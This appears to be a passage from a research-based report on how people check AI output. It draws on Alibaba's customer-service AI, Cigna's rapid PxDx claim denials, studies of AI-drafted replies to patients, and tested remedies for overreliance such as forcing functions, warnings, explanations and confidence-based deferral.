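Wang and colleagues emphasise that workers who stepped in early, on their own judgement and before the customer became annoyed, kept up their effort better and limited the fall in quality. This comparison is less reliable than the one between workers with and without AI, because the escalations were not randomly assigned. Workers may have taken over chats that looked easy to save, and the customers who became angry may have had problems that no one could solve.

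The algorithm may have contributed to the delay. A worker with several other chats open has a good reason to leave the AI alone until an alert arrives. If the algorithm detects a customer's frustration late, the worker notices it late too, which would be an omission error. A more sensitive algorithm would alert workers sooner, but it would also interrupt them for customers who were doing fine.

Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, also suggested to Tuck School of Business that workers try less because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around. She compares this to learned helplessness, the passivity of people who have come to believe that their actions make no difference. Her explanation fits the low effort, but the number of messages a worker sends can't show what they believed. A worker who has nothing to offer except another apology may reasonably keep it short.

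The AI also helped customers who never dealt with it. When workers had the AI, they switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves and returned to them sooner. Those chats became slightly faster and received higher ratings. When Alibaba assessed workload, it counted an AI-eligible chat as a full chat even if the AI did most of the work. Workers therefore kept some of the time the AI saved, and seem to have spent it on their other customers. A company that gave less credit for AI-handled chats, and sent workers more customers to make up the difference, might not see this benefit.

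The AI in the experiment is more than two years old, and newer systems would probably fail less often. Employers would still have to decide who takes over when a system fails and how much to pay that person for doing so.

### Could pay explain the weak effort?

Taobao's workers were remote gig workers. Alibaba paid them by the chat and normally multiplied that pay by a bonus based on service quality. During the experiment, it kept this arrangement for the chats that workers handled themselves. For AI-eligible chats, it paid them by volume, whether the AI or a person handled the chats.

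If the quality bonus did not apply to AI-eligible chats, workers had little financial reason to spend time calming customers who were angry with the AI. Suppose a worker has five spare minutes and two customers, one who is furious with the AI and one who has an ordinary complaint. Calming the first might turn a rating of 1 into a 3, but the worker would earn the same fee. Spending the time on the second could raise the worker's bonus. This incentive would explain the low effort on angry customers and the better ratings on workers' own chats.

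Pay alone can't explain why workers handled technical failures so much better, because Alibaba paid the same way for both kinds of escalation. But it could have contributed, because the longer it takes to handle an escalation well, the more a flat fee discourages workers from doing so. A technical problem may need only one action that the AI could not perform, while an angry customer may need a long conversation for the same fee.

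Some of the fall in ratings could also be due to pay if workers without the AI still earned the quality bonus when they handled the same standardised problems, because the experiment would then have changed pay along with the technology. Alibaba could test this by offering a random half of its supervisors a bonus for the ratings of chats they take over. If effort rose only in that half, pay would be part of the cause, but if it stayed low in both, late handovers or discouragement would be more likely causes.

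Wang and colleagues consider assigning supervision to specialists, who might step in sooner. They warn that specialists would spend their days with upset customers and could lose the skills they need for ordinary chats. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone who does such work. These proposals are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

### Mass review of insurance claims

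A system can also allow people to approve its decisions without checking them. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The process, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. When the two don't match, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company. Former employees said these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said, estimating that signing 50 took ten seconds.

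Response time is usually weak evidence of checking, but nobody can study a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A doctor could perhaps compare two codes in that time, or read the coverage rule once and apply it to a batch of similar claims. Whether that is enough depends on what the doctor is supposed to decide. Such a check might confirm that the software applied the list correctly, but not that a particular patient needed a test for a reason the codes left out.

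ProPublica described one such patient, a doctor. Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test, calling it medically unnecessary, though the test had confirmed a deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, and paid only after an outside reviewer judged the test appropriate, seven months after he had it.

The economics resemble those of the support agent who skips the order record. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test cost less than denying it that way. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. That would not cover a full review, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors did very little checking.

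Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Such a count shows how fast they work, but mistakes are discovered mainly when patients appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to do so.

Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx is simple code-matching software that does not use AI, and that it applies the software to claims for about 50 low-cost procedures after patients have received them. It says that it automatically pays 94% of these claims, that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Cigna also says that the savings go to employers and other clients, and that patients who use in-network doctors should not have to pay for a denied claim.

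If the 94% figure also held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims. That is relevant to whether Cigna built the process mainly to pay or to refuse claims, but it doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the refusals. This also isn't a clear case of automation bias, because the reporting describes doctors who had no practical opportunity to weigh the evidence, whatever they thought of the software. Training them to be more sceptical would help little if they still had to clear tens of thousands of cases a month.

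Several patients sued in July 2023, arguing that Cigna had promised them decisions by a medical director. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), found that three of the six patients could not sue over the use of PxDx because it had not been used to review their claims. Courthouse News reported that the judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified which terms of their insurance plans entitled them to the money.

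The judge let other claims proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans in members' interests. Cigna had argued that its process satisfied the promise of a decision by a medical director. According to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' account of the review was true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

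Cigna (2025) then denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an algorithm. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the allegation of 1.2-second reviews inaccurate and said medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. Both sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to argue that they should represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. Under their proposal, further filings on that question would run until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

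## AI-drafted replies to patients

Many patients can write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website or app linked to the hospital's electronic health records. Clinicians may handle up to 20 such messages and spend 50 minutes in the inbox each day, more than a third of it outside working hours, according to figures cited in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025). In April 2023, the health records company Epic announced a pilot in which AI drafted the replies. Many American health systems have since adopted the tool, according to the American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*.

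In the early versions, software sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. It then gave GPT-4 the message, instructions for that category and a few details from the patient's record, such as age and allergies. The clinician saw the draft beside the patient's message, with one button to open the draft for editing and another to start a blank reply. Sending a draft therefore took more than the single click that Alibaba's agents needed.

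### Two pilots in California

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes a five-week pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023 with 162 clinicians, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. On average, they started from the draft in 20% of the replies that had one. The average reply took 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that chance could explain.

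The pilot could easily have missed a small time saving. Clinicians had a draft for 75% of their replies and used one in roughly 15% of all replies. If each draft they used had saved 30 seconds, the average reply time would have fallen by less than 5 seconds. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 6 seconds shorter to 29 seconds longer, which includes a saving of that size.

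Clinicians did report feeling less burdened by the work and less exhausted. Their average burden score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long, which would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that AI makes tasks feel easier without making them faster. But fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from enthusiasm for a new tool.

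Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues ran a stronger test at the University of California San Diego (*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 2024). They randomly chose 25 of 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately, while the other 27 waited three weeks. Another 70 physicians, who had not volunteered, formed a second comparison group.

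Across 10,679 replies, AI drafts increased reading time, from opening a message to starting a reply, by an estimated 22%. Writing time, from starting the reply to sending it, fell by 6%, which could be due to chance. Replies became 18% longer. Before the pilot, volunteers typically spent about 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing, so the drafts added about 6 seconds of reading and saved about 4 seconds of writing.

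The evidence that drafts lengthen replies is stronger than the evidence that they lengthen reading time. In the first three weeks, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds among physicians with drafts, but it also rose from 25 to 29 seconds among volunteers still waiting for them. Over the same weeks, the median reply grew from 214 to 304 characters among physicians with drafts and shrank from 276 to 252 among those waiting.

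### Later studies of response time

More recent results have been mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings and a near-universal need for editing.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of their 919 replies but often deleted most of it. The researchers counted a draft as kept if it had at least a 10% word match with the message sent. The table gives medians, so reading and writing times do not add up to the total.

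| | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds | 34 |
| Draft kept | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds | 54 |
| Draft mostly discarded | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds | 37 |

Clinicians who kept the draft spent less time writing but more time reading, and their total time was about the same as for a blank reply. Their replies were 20 words longer, which helps only if patients needed the extra words. Starting from a draft and then discarding it seems to have been slowest, although the differences in total time could be due to chance.

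Soumik Mandal and colleagues analysed the activity logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 for *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Staff started from the AI draft 19% of the time. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft, about 7% less than the 355 seconds without one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

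The time saved may also depend on who is replying. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a pilot with 323 clinicians and support staff in which using a draft saved 13 seconds on average. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only 3, perhaps because clinicians get more of the questions that require medical judgement.

### Why the results differ

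As at Alibaba, comparing replies with and without AI can be misleading, because staff in New York and the Netherlands chose when to use a draft. Suppose a refill request takes 100 seconds to answer and a question about a new symptom takes 200, with or without a draft. If clinicians use drafts only for refills, replies that start from a draft will look 100 seconds faster even though the drafts save no time. Selective use could explain some or all of the 24 seconds saved in New York. The San Diego study largely avoids this problem because it compared all the physicians' replies, whether or not they had used the draft.

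Reading a draft also takes time, even if the clinician then ignores it. Mandal and colleagues estimated that reviewing the draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. If the message takes 20 seconds to read, reading both would take 47 seconds.

The New York system drafted an answer to every message, although 80% of messages never received a reply. At the study's rates, staff would start from the draft for about 4 of every 100 messages, saving 96 seconds in total. If they spent one second glancing at each of the other 96 drafts, they would lose all the time saved.

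Many drafts also lacked information that the clinician had. The Stanford system used the patient's last clinic note but little else from the record, while the system examined in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* had access to medications but not clinic notes. An AI with so little information can write a polite general answer, but the clinician still has to look up the patient's history and fit the answer to it.

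Giving the AI more of the patient's record seems to improve its drafts. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems at the Mayo Clinic that first searched the patient's records for relevant information. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. They judged that about 70% of the Mayo drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The systems also used different language models and instructions, so access to records may not explain the whole difference. The researchers excluded messages that depended on information the models could not reach, and they did not measure editing time.

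Even a good draft may save little time if the clinician checks it properly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. They changed only about 8% of the text but reported no significant time saving, which the paper attributes to their duty to verify everything. If a hospital's response times fall sharply, it should find out whether the drafts have improved or clinicians have stopped checking them.

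### How much of a draft a doctor would keep

Researchers at Dartmouth estimated how much clinicians would need to edit AI drafts by comparing the drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, presented in July 2026). The hospital was not using AI to answer patients, so no clinician edited these drafts at work.

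Suppose a doctor would write four sentences, and the AI's draft has ten, of which two match the doctor's. The share of the draft worth keeping, called precision, is 2/10. The share of the doctor's reply that the draft already contains, called recall, is 2/4. The researchers combined the two into a single score:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score here is 0.29. The best models in the study scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing.

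That reduction is relative to a useless draft, not a blank page. In the example, the doctor deletes eight of the draft's ten sentences and adds two, which is ten changes. If the draft had nothing in common with the intended reply, the doctor would have to delete all ten sentences and add four, or 14 changes, so the real draft reduces editing by 29%. But a doctor starting from a blank page would write only four sentences. The draft saves time only if reading ten sentences and deleting eight is quicker than writing the two that the doctor keeps.

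The score may also exaggerate how much doctors would change. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another, scored only 0.24, so much of the mismatch reflects ordinary differences between clinicians. Doctors might also accept a sensible draft that differs from what they would have written.

The differences in content are more informative. The table shows the share of replies containing each element. The AI figures are averages for three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The models had no special training or instructions for this task.

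| | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models tended to give an assessment when a clinician would have asked for more information. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Training the models on the elements of a good reply helped, raising the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 29%.

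Editing AI drafts may take physicians longer than writing replies themselves, according to Dartmouth's announcement. The study measured expected edits rather than time, so it does not show this, but the researchers plan to measure time in future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that physicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially.

### Four faulty drafts

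Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in drafted replies. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained a serious fault, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- a misspelled medication name
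- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that a patient's symptoms could be urgent signs of a blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each fault, and only one physician corrected all four. Physicians who sent the outdated vaccine advice made a commission error, while those who overlooked a possible clot that the draft did not mention made an omission error.

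Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each fault, at least a fifth must have edited the message but left the fault in place. A hospital that used editing as evidence of checking would have counted these physicians as careful.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 who called them safe had just sent a faulty reply. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 error-free drafts may have made physicians less vigilant. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors to test it.

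The study had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it cannot show how many errors the drafts added. That number probably differs between the four faults. A doctor writing from scratch would be unlikely to misspell the drug's name in the same way, but might give the same outdated vaccine advice or mistake the child's symptoms for a stomach bug.

With only 20 participants, the miss rates are also imprecise. If 13 of 20 doctors miss a fault, the true rate among similar doctors could be from about 41% to 85%. Doctors might take more care with real patients, and those in hospitals use few of the drafts, so many bad ones are never sent. But the experiment is good evidence that a doctor's review does not reliably remove serious errors.

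The error rate of real drafts is harder to estimate. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, asked a physician to examine 100 drafts from Stanford's system. The physician found errors in 57, mostly in clinical reasoning, a category that included advice inconsistent with the clinic's procedures. The researchers chose half of the drafts because an automated checker had flagged them, so the rate among ordinary drafts is probably lower. Only one physician judged the drafts, and many of the errors may have been minor.

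### How a draft changes the answer

A draft can influence a doctor's advice even when it contains no obvious error. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, using 100 invented questions from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists first answered questions in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were acceptable to send.

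The oncologists' own answers averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to the AI drafts than to the oncologists' own answers. The AI drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse than the oncologists' answers did. They were less likely to include a request to come in for an examination or a description of what the doctor would do next.

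Doctors also agreed with each other more when they edited AI drafts. Their replies scored 0.10 for agreement without AI and 0.52 with it, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen, Guevara and colleagues see signs of automation bias and anchoring in these results, and suggest that doctors may have adopted the AI's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

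That is a reasonable concern, but automation bias is not the only possible explanation for the results. A busy doctor may leave self-care advice out of a 34-word reply because it takes too long to write, but gladly keep it when the draft already includes it. Two doctors who start from the same draft will also agree more than two who start from nothing. To show automation bias, the study would have needed to find doctors keeping wrong advice, or leaving out a necessary instruction because the draft omitted it.

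The missing instructions matter most. The oncologists judged that 11 of 156 drafts (7%) could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or didn't make that clear. If a doctor who would have written "come in today" instead edits a long, sensible explanation of the symptom, the patient gets a more informative reply but might stay at home.

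The oncologists said the drafts made them more efficient in 77% of cases, but the researchers did not time them. The oncologists also had to edit every draft, while clinicians in hospitals can discard a draft they disagree with. The study therefore shows how drafts influence the people who use them, but may overstate the effect on replies overall.

### The tone of the drafts

Clinicians often rate AI drafts as kinder than their colleagues' replies. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, primary care physicians rated AI drafts higher than human replies for communication and similarly for information. The difference in communication ratings came from replies written by physicians rather than other staff, possibly because physicians had answered the harder messages.

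Some of the San Diego physicians disliked the drafts' "overly nice" tone, but one said it "makes me feel better sending it". In New York, physicians were more likely to use short, neutral drafts, and support staff were more receptive to warmer ones.

In replies to patients, as in customer service chats, caring words are only one kind of empathy. The drafts examined in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* contained many expressions of respect, but they often failed to recognise and respond to the patient's emotions and often failed to ask appropriate follow-up questions. This suggests that a warm draft can still miss what the patient is worried about.

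Patients may also wonder whether a doctor or an AI wrote the kind words in a reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises an experiment in which participants correctly identified 73% of replies by GPT but only 50% of replies by doctors. If patients are no better at telling them apart, doctors may sometimes get no credit for replies they wrote themselves.

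A doctor and an AI may write different parts of the same message. One San Diego patient wrote about a prescription, vaccines and a coming trip to Thailand. The physician kept the AI draft's friendly remarks about the Fourth of July and the trip, but replaced its offer to prescribe a new dose with concerns about side effects and a question about what the patient wanted. The reply ended with a standard notice that part of it had been generated automatically, without identifying which part.

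## Ways to make people check, and what they cost in time

An employer can get people to check AI suggestions more carefully, but checking takes time and may also lead them to reject good advice. In the earlier customer service example, 5% of drafts are wrong, and opening the order record takes 60 seconds and reveals 80% of the errors. An agent who checks 100 drafts this way spends 100 minutes and prevents 4 errors, or 25 minutes per error prevented, which is a useful benchmark for other remedies.

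### Answering first, or waiting for the advice

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement of similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison designs, the AI's answer and an explanation appeared immediately.

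| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing prevented many errors, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

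Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing probably also made people use less of the AI's good advice. A quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, and the figures imply that people's accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Per 100 questions, people would gain about 5 correct answers where the AI was wrong and lose about 4 where it was right.

A more accurate AI would make this trade worse. At the same rates, if 5% of the AI's answers were wrong, people would gain about 1 correct answer in 100 and lose nearly 5. The gains and losses would cancel out at an error rate of about 21%. The estimated loss is imprecise and could be zero. A customer service agent who rejects a good draft may also write an equally good reply, which takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Even with no loss of accuracy, a 30-second wait for each of 100 drafts would take 50 minutes and prevent about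 one error, which is half as efficient as opening the order record.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Forcing seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers, including the replacement ingredient, rose from 2% to 11%. The share among other participants rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

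Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A pause helps less when the right answer is hard to work out, perhaps because it gives people time to think but no new evidence.

Benk (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared an AI that recommends an answer with a "hypothesis-driven" design meant to help people test possible answers themselves. People took longer with the hypothesis-driven design (48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 with recommendations) but were no more accurate. Recommendations made people more inclined to give one of the two answers, and this shift grew with practice. The hypothesis-driven design caused no significant shift, so the extra 20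 seconds may have protected people's own standards of judgement.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's seems most useful when they are in a hurry. In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure followed flawed advice less often if they answered first, although they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. A shop could also choose a first question that agents can only answer by looking at the right evidence. If they have to enter the return period from the order record before the draft appears, they will have made the most important check by the time they read it.

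### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes only a few seconds to read, so even a small benefit could justify it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples for them and mislabelled 10, all with one particular mixture of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

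In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misjudged the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The ranges cover two versions of the task. The warning in the first column is the statement that 20% of the recommendations were wrong.

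| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, no warning | 29% | 24–35% | 35% |
| With AI, warning | 13% | 15–19% | 32% |
| Without AI throughout | – | – | 4% |
| After AI, no warning | 19% | 24–31% | 24% |
| After AI, warning | 7% | 13–14% | 15% |

The warning greatly reduced errors in the first two experiments, but in the third it had almost no effect while people were using the AI. The last two experiments used the same message and almost the same procedure, so much of the difference between them may be chance. Their average suggests that the warning prevented about 8 errors for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. In the first experiment, warned participants did about as well as the others on the remaining samples, so the warning did not clearly reduce their use of good advice.

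Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak. People who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of the critical samples, compared with 13% for those who read "20% wrong", and the difference was not significant. Vicente and Matute also conclude from the third experiment that warnings make people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after it is removed. At that stage, unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never had AI, while warned participants did not. But testing the effect of the warnings requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and those groups did not differ significantly.

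Lack of knowledge about the AI's errors was not the main problem. In the first experiment, people without accuracy information estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. Yet they followed its mistakes most often. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people who had AI help said they had noticed errors.

If the 8-point effect carried over to customer service, a warning at the start of the day would prevent about 0.4 errors in 100 drafts. Opening every order record would prevent ten times as many, but it would take 100 minutes instead of seconds. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and agents may stop noticing a warning they see every morning. A warning that drafts often get promotional orders wrong would probably help more, because agents would know which records to open.

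### Explanations

An explanation can help people find an error or make the error more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

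None of the explanations made people significantly more or less accurate. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from people following its wrong predictions. About 23% of the people given persuasive explanations did better than the AI, compared with about 31% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

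Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The explanations appeared word by word, and the timer started only after the full text had appeared, so the published times understate how much time all three styles added. At the researchers' settings, a 100-word explanation would have taken about six seconds to appear.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found evidence that explaining an AI's advice has two opposing effects on how people use it. They had 200 people estimate prices with an AI's advice, with or without an explanation of the factors behind it. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations (changes from a right answer to a wrong one). But transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold it responsible for the decision,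 and both were associated with more negative consultations. The researchers randomly assigned explanations but not trust or feelings of responsibility, so the experiment is better evidence of these associations than of cause and effect.

An explanation is most useful when it makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A draft that says "the 14-day return period has passed" gives the agent nothing to check it against. Suppose the software instead displays the line of the order record that mentions the 30-day promotion, and comparing it with the draft takes 5 seconds. If this catches as many errors as opening the full record, the checking time needed to prevent one error falls from 25 minutes to about 2. The agent then has a reason to check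 whenever a mistake costs them more than $1.25, such as a $2 loss, whereas before it had to cost more than $15.

### Several AI advisers, one of which disagrees

A second AI could alert people to mistakes by disagreeing with the first. In the first study in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people received advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an initial answer, read each AI's prediction and explanation, then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

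In two of the three tasks, participants made better decisions with three AIs than with one. In the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs brought no further improvement. The next table gives ranges across the tasks for cases where a participant's first answer differed from that of most AIs in a panel of three.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
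| Kept a right answer when most AIs were wrong | 21–42% | 60–75% |
| Switched to the right answer when most AIs were right | 54–90% | 31–46% |

When one AI dissented, people followed wrong advice much less often, but they also followed good advice much less often. Their final answers in these cases were right 47% to 51% of the time with a dissenter and 53% to 57% without one. Dissent arose when the AIs happened to disagree, probably more often in difficult cases, and was not assigned at random. The table therefore does not show what would happen if a company added a dissenting AI to every case.

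It made sense for people to trust a divided panel less. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time when one disagrees. Real AIs often make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less informative. Three models without access to the order record could easily agree that the customer with the coat has only 14 days.

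Reading three drafts also takes about three times as long as reading one. A company could save most of the extra time by having software compare the drafts and alert the agent only when they differ on something important, such as the return period. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test this, as their participants had to read every explanation and answer a question about it.

### Accountability and pay

Making people answer for their decisions gives them a reason to check, but they may respond by trying to look independent. In an online experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images and could revise their answer when an AI disagreed. Concern about how others would see their use of AI made them 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow it, although they knew that it was 85% accurate and their own answers in these cases were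 right only about 25% of the time. They took no longer to decide, so there is no sign that they checked more carefully. At those accuracy rates, following the AI less often would add almost 3 mistakes per 100 disagreements.

Accountability for results may work better. In later work with the flight simulator, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. A manager who reviews whether customers got the right answer would be closer to this kind of accountability than one who praises agents for rewriting drafts.

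Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. In the film-question experiments, it raised accuracy but did little to restore "I don't know" answers. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, rewards combined with feedback doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected.

The size of the incentive matters too. Suppose a mistake already costs an agent $2 on average, and a 60-second check would be worthwhile for the agent only if that average rose by $13. If the shop inspects one chat in ten, it would have to fine the agent $130 for each mistake it finds. Few agents would accept such a fine, and those who did might spend too long on easy questions. Cutting the check to 5 seconds would make it worthwhile without any fine.

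### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

All these remedies assume that a person should decide every case. Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking experiment to work out which cases people should decide. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could look the statement up online. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win $20 in a lottery that favoured accurate participants.

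Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. Let V(x) be the chance that a person who has seen x gets the right answer. To maximise accuracy, the AI should decide whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person shown the probability is right |
|---|---|---|
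| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was uncertain but worse when it was confident. The two did equally well when the AI's probability was 33% or 69%, so the best policy was to give people the cases between those values and let the AI decide the rest.

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, and this reduced effort only modestly lowered the quality of their own information. They still contradicted the AI's confident predictions too often, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their tendency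 to give the AI too little weight would raise it by only 0.1.

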